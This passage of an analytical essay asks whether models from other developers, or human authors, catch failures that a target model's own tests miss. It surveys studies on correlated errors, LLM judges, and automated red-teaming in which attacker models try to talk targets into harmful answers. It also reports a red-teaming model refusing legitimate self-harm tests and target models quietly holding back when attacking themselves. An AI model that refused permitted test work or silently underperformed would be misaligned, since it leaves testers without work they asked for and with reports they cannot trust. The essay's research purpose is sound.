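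An important limitation of planted errors is that the model didn't make them. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may lack the knowledge to recognise the rest, which is closer to the misconception described earlier.

Konstantinou and colleagues' results also suggest that whether the model wrote the program itself matters less than one might expect. In their last experiment, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and the next message asked for tests. The detection rate was about 14%, compared with 25% when the tests were written from the description in a fresh conversation. For individual models, the rate fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, almost the same drop as when the program appeared in a fresh prompt. Starting a new conversation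 may therefore help little if the tester pastes the program into it.

### The author declines to write some cases

Safety training can make a model refuse to write a legitimate test because the request looks harmful. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda says the model running an automated red-teaming tool from the security firm Dreadnode sometimes refused to put together tests on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The team therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge in a study of Meta's Llama Scout.

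Dheekonda gives no refusal rate, so the size of the gap is unknown. Unlike a wrong assertion or a missing null input, an outright refusal is easy to notice, so a tester can log it and pass the request to another author. But an automated pipeline may drop the refused cases without reporting them, leaving the suite with the fewest tests on the subjects where a failure could do the most harm.

### Are these blind spots shared with the target?

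In the formula for missed failures, weak test writing raises the first term, while a shared blind spot raises the covariance. Separating these two causes requires either one author testing faults from several sources or several authors testing the same faults.

Much of the evidence above lacks such a comparison. Shi and colleagues treated every function as correct, so they had no faulty programs. Their results show which inputs models neglect, but not whether model-written programs fail on those inputs. They also point out that human-written tests have long favoured ordinary inputs, so the habit is not unique to models. In the main TCGBench experiment, people wrote the faulty programs, so a missed fault there is mostly evidence of a weak test suite.

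Ma and colleagues make one comparison between sources, and it suggests the opposite. Model-written tests missed faults in human-written programs much more often than faults in model-written ones. Taken at face value, this means the tests were better suited to models' errors. I would not put much weight on it, because the models' errors were also more alike than people's, and a few tests can catch many similar errors. The comparison also does not show that the two sets of faults were equally hard to catch.

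Another result in the same paper fits a shared blind spot better. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written programs to LeetCode, a site with its own test suites. The programs had already passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that uses models to generate test inputs. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. But LeetCode's tests may be more thorough, in which case they would also have caught more faults in programs that people wrote.

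The strongest signs that a model has the same blind spots when it writes and when it checks come from models working on their own errors. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, models' tests missed about 75% of their own faults even when the models could not see the program. In Tsui's experiment, models missed at least 89% of their own uncorrected errors even when those errors appeared to be someone else's. Neither number measures how much the blind spots are shared, because some of the errors would be hard for any author to find. The missing control would be to give the same task descriptions to another developer's model of similar ability and see whether its tests detect many more than 25% of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' study.

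## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

A second developer's model can make up for the target's blind spots only if it doesn't make the same errors. Most research on shared errors covers answering questions, judging and programming, not writing tests. It is still relevant to test writing, because a model that would answer a question wrongly is likely to put the same wrong answer in the oracle.

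Suppose a test author's own answers serve as the answer key. If the author is also wrong on a share *a* of the target's errors, and gives the same wrong answer as the target on a share *s* of those, then the test will miss *a* × *s* of the target's errors. With *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, that is 30%. On another 20%, the two give different wrong answers, so the test still reports a failure, although its answer key is wrong.

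### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, which Stanford runs, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the average was 60%. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices among them would match one third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

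Models that choose independently can still agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75% of the wrong answers to a question fall on one option, and 15% and 10% on the other two, such models will pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The Helm figure therefore doesn't prove that models learned the same mistakes from the same training text. This matters little to a tester, because a tempting wrong answer can end up in the oracle either way.

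Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes a pair of models agree on errors. Coming from the same company increased agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture, which was recorded only in the Hugging Face data, added nearly 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, predicted agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, six times the effect of sharing a company. On Hugging Face, the same difference added only 5 points.

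Models from different companies don't always make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

In a further experiment, the most accurate model from each company graded the other models, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

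### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to account for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Error consistency* subtracts this expected share from the observed share, then divides by the largest possible excess, which here is 18 percentage points. If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of zero means that their errors coincide no more than accuracy alone predicts, and a score of one means that they get exactly the same questions wrong.

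Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) changed this measure in two ways in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, so it reflects *s* as well as *a*. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, not just its first choice. Two models that each split their probability almost evenly between the same two options therefore count as about half in agreement, even if their first choices differ.

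Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by this measure, and the pattern remained after adjusting for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

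They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' result. This may be partly because strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard questions and those with a tempting wrong option, where other strong models also go wrong. CAPA's correction for chance treats all wrong options as equally likely, so it can't remove this effect. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and I wouldn't assume that the trend has continued at the same rate.

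### Nine judges worth two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

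The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which by Kish's formula makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the nine were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges, and the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a tester would need an answer key to know which judge that was.

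Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same three datasets. By Kish's formula, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between two models. But the comparison favors people because their most common answer defined the correct one. There could be few pairs that most people got wrong, while most models could be wrong on any pair. The human estimate also comes from random draws from the pooled labels, not from a panel of ten individuals.

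Disagreement among people explains little of the correlation between models. Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of human disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors within each level, which left an average correlation of 0.06. Three levels are crude, but the result suggests that the pairs that are hard for these models are often not hard for people. The models may also apply the labels differently than people do. On the pairs that all nine got wrong, 51% of the wrong answers were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs.

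### A different model or a different developer?

Two other 2026 studies help separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the developer. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models from seven developers check 12,726 product listings, using three differently written prompts for each model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used reasoning problems to compare repeated answers from one model, three Qwen models of different sizes, and four models from different developers. The table also includes Kohli's sentence pairs.

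| Correlation between the errors of | Product listings | Reasoning problems | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked again | 0.53 | 0.68 | – |
| Two models from one family | – | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Two models from different families | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The tasks differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a column. Scarinci and colleagues call their 0.53 a within-family correlation, but each of their families is a single model under three prompts, so the figure belongs in the first row.

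Most of the drop in correlation seems to come from switching to any different model, even a sibling. Going from a sibling to another developer's model lowers the correlation by only about 0.05 in both columns that allow the comparison. By Kish's formula, on Liu's problems, two answers from one model count as 1.19 independent opinions, answers from two siblings as 1.32, and answers from two developers' models as 1.36. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective number of judges to 1.93.

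Mixing developers can still improve results. With three judgements per product listing, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. Liu found a much larger gain on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, where a vote among four developers' models solved 21 and a vote among 32 answers from one model solved 13. When Liu compared panels of equal size and average accuracy, the mixed panels still did better by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points, though 30 problems is a small sample.

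*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from using a model from another family. Each model read the same evidence on 300 claims and classified each one as supported, refuted, undecidable for lack of information, or subject to conflicting evidence. Error consistency, which is higher when two models tend to get the same claims wrong, was 0.78 between Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.52 between Qwen 27B and the smaller Qwen 9B.

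The two larger models made similar mistakes largely because both were cautious. Of Qwen 27B's 141 wrong verdicts, 113 were "not enough information". For example, one claim was that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Both larger models answered "not enough information", while Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had.

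Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a procedure in which some models proposed quotations as evidence and an auditor model decided what each quotation showed. They expected an auditor from another family to repeat fewer of the errors that Qwen 27B made alone. On claims that Qwen 27B had got wrong, 32 of 59 verdicts were wrong with Gemma as auditor, and 24 of 52 were wrong with Qwen 27B itself as auditor. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that using another family helps. The researchers developed the judges' prompt on the 9B model and switched off reasoning for every model, so other settings might change how often the larger models decline to decide.

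### Programs that fail together

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment by having coding agents write 69 versions of the anti-missile program. The agents ran on models from several developers and wrote in Python, Rust or Pascal. Forty-eight versions passed the entry check of 200 tests. Of a million random inputs, 429 made at least two versions fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

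Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average single version to 131 for the average group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed less than once.

The average of 131 failures comes entirely from 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The other 11,844 never failed, so those 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is more than the average single version. A vote of three can fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two versions fail, so the 5,452 groups failed on nearly all of them. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share 10 more. Other patterns could give the same totals, but a large group of versions must have failed on almost the same inputs.

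If a tester used one member of such a group as the oracle for another and both gave the same wrong output, the comparison would show no fault. Adding models from more developers wouldn't reliably prevent this. Ron and colleagues found that failures overlapped strongly between versions written by different agents and in different languages. They trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clarifying it might remove more of them than adding another model would.

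Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, provide a check for any two programs that have run on the same tests. If one fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, independence predicts

expected joint failures = *F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

Suppose two programs fail 10 and 20 of 100 tests. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to fail two of the same tests. If they fail eight of the same tests, that is about five standard deviations more than expected. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so a few difficult tests can produce an excess on their own, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce this problem, though difficulty will still vary within each group.

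The method was applied to programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models shared fewer failures than programs by the same model, but still far more than they would if failures were independent. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. For groups of programs from a single model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

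When the researchers read the faulty programs, they found that different patterns of failed tests often came from the same fault. Test results can therefore make two programs look more different than they are.

### Does the test format create the agreement?

Some of the agreement may come from the question format. If two models both tend to pick option A when unsure, they will often give the same wrong answer without sharing any mistaken belief. An error in the benchmark's answer key has a similar effect, because every model that gets the question right is marked wrong for giving the same answer.

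Kohli tested whether the order of the labels mattered by reversing it in the prompt. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.391 to 0.399. The judges replied with words, not letters, so a preference for certain letters can't explain those results. In a separate task, the judges chose the better of two responses labelled A and B, and all nine favoured A even though the prompt warned against it. This shared preference probably contributed to the average correlation of 0.440 in that task.

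The programs provide further evidence that models fail on the same inputs even when there are no answer letters to choose from. But a preference for certain letters could still explain part of Kim and colleagues' 60% figure for matching wrong answers. To test this, researchers could give each model the options in its own random order and compare the content of the options chosen.

The question format affects *s* more clearly than *a*. Liu's panel of four models never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer across two mathematics competitions with a total of 60 open-ended problems, and did so on 0.4% of a larger set of 500 problems. The rate was 3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and 14% on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Liu attributes the last figure to the multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to match. That can't be the whole explanation,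 since ten options should produce fewer accidental matches than four. The panel was also right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which is surprisingly low for these models and may point to a problem in the set-up.

Models sometimes agree on wrong answers to open-ended questions too. On OlympiadBench, another set of mathematics problems, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer 4% of the time. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a convention that every model followed, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

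When two judges can only answer "pass" or "fail", *s* is always 1, because if both are wrong they must have given the same verdict. A second developer's model is therefore probably more useful for checking exact, open-ended answers than for giving a second verdict on whether a reply is acceptable.

### What to measure before choosing a second model

A tester can estimate *a* and *s* directly by asking each candidate model questions that the target is known to have answered wrongly, and counting how often the candidate gives the same wrong answer. The tester should also count how often the candidate is wrong where the target is right, because each such case would become a false alarm.

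Pavlíček and colleagues' counts show how such a comparison might look. Suppose Qwen 27B, which gave 141 wrong verdicts, is the target and another model's verdicts serve as the answer key. The third candidate, Nemotron, is from Nvidia.

| Model supplying the key | Target's errors it also gets wrong | Target's errors that would pass | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 88 | 65 | about 20 |
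| Gemma 4 31B | 124 | 115 | about 16 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 132 | 109 | about 65 |

The smaller sibling would have exposed 76 of the target's errors and Gemma only 26. I wouldn't conclude that siblings make better test authors, since the result depends largely on how readily each model declined to decide. But a tester who chose Gemma because it came from a different developer would have exposed fewer errors on this task.

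Choosing by the correlation alone can also favor the worse candidate. Suppose one candidate is wrong on 40% of the target's errors and matches the target's answer in 80% of those cases, so it misses 32% of the errors. A weaker candidate is wrong on 70% of the target's errors and matches its answer in 50% of those cases. The weaker candidate looks more independent because it matches the target less often when both are wrong, but it misses 35% of the errors and will probably raise more false alarms.

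The sample has to be fairly large and come from the kind of task the tests will cover. With 30 known failures, an estimate that 60% would pass has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, while with 200 the margin is about 7. The candidates should not have helped find the known failures. A candidate that did will look better than it is, because the sample will leave out failures it can't recognise.

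## Does a different language model write different tests?

Two models can make different mistakes and still propose the same tests. Only one of them may get the car-wash question wrong, but if neither includes it in its tests, both will miss the target's failure on it. Correlations between models' wrong answers therefore don't show whether the models choose different inputs.

### Do models have the same ideas?

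In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when a request has many good answers. They selected 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations, including requests for a motto and a phone case description, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The study covers more than 70 models and reports on 25 in detail.

Jiang and colleagues compared answers using an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several identical phrases to describe a phone case.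 Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may offer less variety than its size suggests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas have nothing in common. They therefore took the answers of 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas both by having Claude Fable 5 label them and by grouping the embeddings.

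| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs pass that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

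In their re-evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, but the set contained 37 different comparisons. In the original models' answers, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

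The finding that models return to one dominant idea still holds, including for newer models. Within-model similarity in the new sample averaged 0.805, close to the original result. Nobody knows whether people's answers would vary more, because neither study has comparable human data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

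Test cases differ from metaphors, and a tester's instructions are usually narrower than "write a metaphor about time". If test ideas are distributed similarly, though, asking ten models for one idea each will mostly produce the same idea. Less common ideas take many attempts to appear. Shadows came up in 7 of the 750 answers, and at that rate a batch of 100 answers would not include shadows about 39% of the time.

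### What can a second model change?

A second model may know about different subjects, write in a different style, refuse fewer requests or be more capable. The best evidence is about capability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models, with an attacker in each pair trying to talk a target into answering harmful requests. They used four published attack methods and allowed up to 25 attempts per request.

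Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. As the measure of capability, they took each model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. The typical trend across targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). With equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 60% against a target that scores 80% would succeed about 8% of the time, and with the scores reversed, about 71%. A weak model from another developer may therefore find fewer failures than a strong sibling of the target.

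The formula is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Success rates are also a poor measure of how varied the attacks are, since an attacker can succeed on many requests by repeating one trick.

In their review of earlier research, Panfilov and colleagues remark that some strategies found by people, such as spreading a request over several turns, did not emerge naturally from automated pipelines. Once known, these strategies worked on many models. This is consistent with a model being able to write a case but needing someone to supply the idea. Their own experiment can't test the remark, because the attack methods already include examples chosen by people.

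A model's willingness to write attacks can matter as much as its ability, so Panfilov and colleagues retrained their attackers not to refuse. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that targets wrote much worse attacks on themselves than a separate attacker did, because they refused or held back without saying so. But they were better than an outside critic at explaining why an attack had failed, since they could draw on their own reasoning. The study addressed the problem by having a separate session write the attacks, so the result doesn't show that the attacker must come from another developer.

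In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a detector trained on attacks by two Anthropic models caught 99.2% of those models' attacks and 85.5% of attacks by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini therefore wrote some attacks unlike those in the training data, but most were similar enough for the detector to recognise.

### Do models do better on their own tests?

If models in the same family share blind spots, a model should score higher on tests written by its own family than on other tests. Several experiments have had models write questions for one another, but most compare scores, not the failures that each model's questions reveal.

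In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both write and answer test questions. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio on the model's own questions with the ratio on human-written ones. The ratio was higher on the models' own questions, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language. So a model of average ability would appear about 10% better than average on its own mathematics test.

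To find the cause, the team changed one part of the test at a time:

| What came from the model under test | Gain in mathematics | Gain in language |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Most of the advantage came from wrong answer keys that matched the model's own wrong answers. The choice of questions mattered much less, although that comparison used another model, o3-mini, in place of the human annotators. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found a similar pattern. When models wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, their programs passed these tests up to 40% more often than the official tests. The difference was only up to 5% when the models supplied random inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs.

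Pooling questions from several authors reduced the gain in mathematics from about 0.10 to 0.03 with three authors and to less than 0.01 with seven. Much of this drop is dilution, because a model's own questions make up only a third of a three-author pool. Pooling makes the comparison between models fairer, but the pool doesn't necessarily reach more kinds of failure.

A model can still have a smaller advantage on its own tests when they have no answer key that could contain errors. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English, and an independent program scored the translations. In a ranking of the three, each model placed between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the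 model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

The instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were still more like one another than like the other models' texts. The languages probably made this worse. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts broke down into repetition, and each model translated its own broken text better than the other models did. Xu and colleagues could not measure the effect well in widely used languages, where all three models translated almost perfectly.

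They also found that a model may write easier inputs when it has to supply the answer at the same time. Gemini's average error score on its own Bemba texts was 8.5 when it wrote only the text and 2.7 when it wrote the text and a translation together. The change was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. A tester can guard against this by asking for the inputs first and the answers in a separate step.

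In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) avoided wrong answer keys by having models write questions about what a piece of code would print, then running the code to get the answer. A filter removed every question that the model that wrote it could not answer reliably. Four of the five models with questions left did best on their own questions, but the filter had given them an advantage on those. Gould and colleagues also acknowledge that the tournament could miss a blind spot shared by all the models.

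*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) measures missed faults more directly. Several models repaired programs after a change in the software that the programs relied on, and each model's tests then checked every model's repairs. On the 21 tasks for which all the models had written tests, wrong repairs passed at an average rate of 0.161 when the same model had written the repair and the tests, and 0.187 when different models had. If anything, a model's tests were slightly better at catching its own errors than those of other models.

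In another comparison in the same paper, however, Qwen3-8B's own tests let through 24% of the wrong repairs, while a separate writer's tests let through 7%. Both used the same instructions, so the separate writer was probably better at writing tests. Without the full set of pairings, this difference in skill would have looked like a shared blind spot.

### How could an experiment separate skill from shared blind spots?

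In a *crossed design*, every author writes tests for every target. If each target has a list of known failures, a suitable model of the results is

log-odds that author *i* catches a failure of target *j* = constant + skill*ᵢ* + ease*ⱼ* + γ × same*ᵢⱼ*

"Skill" is how well an author writes tests in general, and "ease" is how easy a target's failures are to catch. The last variable is 1 if the author and target belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. A negative γ would mean authors do worse on their own family than expected from their skill and the target's ease.

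*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has the right structure, although its models reviewed programs instead of writing tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to programming problems, and each then reviewed and revised both sets. The table shows the number of solutions fixed minus the number broken:

| | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.5 | +15 | +21 |
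| Written by Claude Opus 4.7 | −10 | 0 |

Claude appears to have been the better reviewer, by 6 solutions on GPT-5.5's work and by 10 on its own. This would explain why an outside reviewer looks better in the top row and worse in the bottom row. If Claude were especially bad at finding its own errors, its advantage should have been smaller on its own work. The larger advantage is only weak evidence against this, because Claude's solutions had few errors to fix and both reviewers fixed only three of them.

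Leaving out some of the pairings removes this check. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares a Qwen and a Gemma attacker on a Gemma target. A difference between them could come from skill or from sharing the target's family, and separating the two would require testing both attackers on a Qwen target as well. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes a similar problem with judges, which may give their own answers higher marks because those answers are better. Panfilov and colleagues' 600 attacker-target pairs include some from the same family, but the paper's main analysis is about capability and doesn't compare those pairs with the rest.

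The experiment also has to count false alarms, because a suite that fails every program would catch every fault. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone. GLM-5.2's suites failed 84% of its own wrong programs, but they passed a correct human-written program only 42% of the time. Claude Fable 5's suites failed 13% of its own wrong programs and passed the correct one 56% of the time. Detection rates alone would hide GLM-5.2's higher rate of false alarms. The 13% is uncertain because it comes from seven software projects.

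The comparison should include at least two models from each family, so that the results can distinguish a model testing itself from a model testing a sibling. The known failures should again come from outside the group of test authors being compared. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for automated auditing, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that researchers planted in them. These models are convenient targets, but planted behaviours are less suitable for measuring shared blind spots because they don't arise from the training that a target shares with its siblings.

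### Can cheaper changes make one author more varied?

Before adding a second model, a tester can try to get more varied tests from the first by raising its temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. High temperatures tend to produce incoherent text unless the least likely words are filtered out. Jiang and colleagues used such a filter, min-p sampling, at a temperature of 2, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. This result is weak evidence about temperature alone, because min-p removes some of the unlikely words that a higher temperature makes more common. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in variety.

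Changing the prompt has clearer effects. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, and all five increased the spread of the embeddings. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of spread. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest prompts. But the number of ideas, adjusted for how common each one was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers with no identifiable idea also roughly doubled. A persona may therefore change the wording of a test more than its content.

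Lists of topics have mixed results. When Yuan and colleagues had each question writer draw on topics proposed by all the writers, the models' advantage on their own mathematics questions fell only from 0.121 to 0.118. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, a written plan of inputs and error conditions doubled two models' coverage of null inputs. A list of specific kinds of input probably helps more than a list of broad subjects.

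Training a model to write tests that succeed can make its tests less varied. In one run in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 79% of a trained attacker's successes came from one kind of attack. Similarly, Perez and colleagues' trained model kept using the word "invisible".

Asking for many candidates at once looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors even though the prompt asked for one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those answers. When a model writes a list, its earlier suggestions are in its context, while separate requests tend to produce the most likely idea again. Most of the lists came from five of the fifteen models, so differences between models may explain part of the result. A fair test of whether a second author helps would compare its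 tests with a longer list from the first author, produced at the same cost.

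## Do human authors find failures that models miss?

People learn from experience as well as from text, so they should notice some failures that language models overlook. People do far better than models in some experiments, while automated methods do better in others. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each test author knew about the target and how many attempts each made.

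### Breaking a particular program

People's largest measured lead over models is in competitive programming. On the site Codeforces, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that makes it fail. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models a similar task in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, using 500 problems from 2024 contests with 200 wrong programs for each.

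The models wrote tests in two conditions. In the first, the author reads only the problem description and writes up to 20 inputs, and the score is the share of wrong programs that at least one input exposes. In the second, the author also sees one wrong program and has one attempt to make it fail. Two strong contestants worked in both conditions on 20 random problems. The table compares their average with the best model, Qwen3-32B, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

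| Wrong programs exposed by | People | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, program hidden | 56.2% | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| Twenty inputs, program hidden | 97.2% | 95.7% | 80.0% |
| One input, program visible | 93.3% | 43.8% | 36.5% |

Seeing the program raised the people's score by 37 percentage points, but 16 of the 19 models scored lower when they could see it than when they wrote a single input without seeing it. This comparison is rough because the two conditions used different samples of wrong programs, but the contrast between people and models is too large for the sampling to explain. When the program was hidden and the author could write 20 inputs, the people's lead over Qwen3-32B shrank to 1.5 points. Their advantage came much more from studying one program and working out where it goes wrong than from thinking of a wide range of inputs.

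The models probably didn't follow the program's logic closely enough. Qwen3-32B exposed 53% of the easy faults and 33% of the hard ones, while the people's score fell only from 95% to 92%. The model also exposed about half of the programs that gave wrong answers but only a fifth of those that ran too slowly. Models that see a faulty program also tend to copy its behaviour into their assertions, but that can't be the cause here, since the test author writes only an input.

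The sample of two people and 20 problems is small, but a gap of 50 points would probably remain in a larger one. The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because all of them date from mid-2025 or earlier. *CodeHacker* (2026), which tries to automate hacking, says that finding an input that breaks a program is often no easier than solving the original problem. If so, models that solve harder problems should also break more programs, and the gap has probably narrowed.

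Progress on complete test suites is better documented. In *AutoCode* (2025), model-written suites that went through several rounds of validation agreed with the official verdicts almost 99% of the time, compared with less than 81% for earlier methods. But writing complete suites was already the task on which the best model came close to human performance.

### Knowing about the bug in advance

In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, the model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had seen each bug's description and patch, and the human authors had not. With that advantage, the model's tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs and the existing human tests caught 5, a result that appears to favour models just as strongly.

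One bug shows how much this helps. A video-downloading program has a function that converts subtitle times into seconds, but the function failed to recognise times that begin with a decimal point, such as ".5s". The model's test checked such times, while the human test checked ordinary values such as "10" and "7s", an empty string and a string of letters. A developer who had just read the patch might well have written the model's test.

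The human baseline is also at a disadvantage because the existing tests have usually already missed the bugs that people report. Catching 5 of 29 such bugs is therefore little evidence of how many others those tests caught during development.

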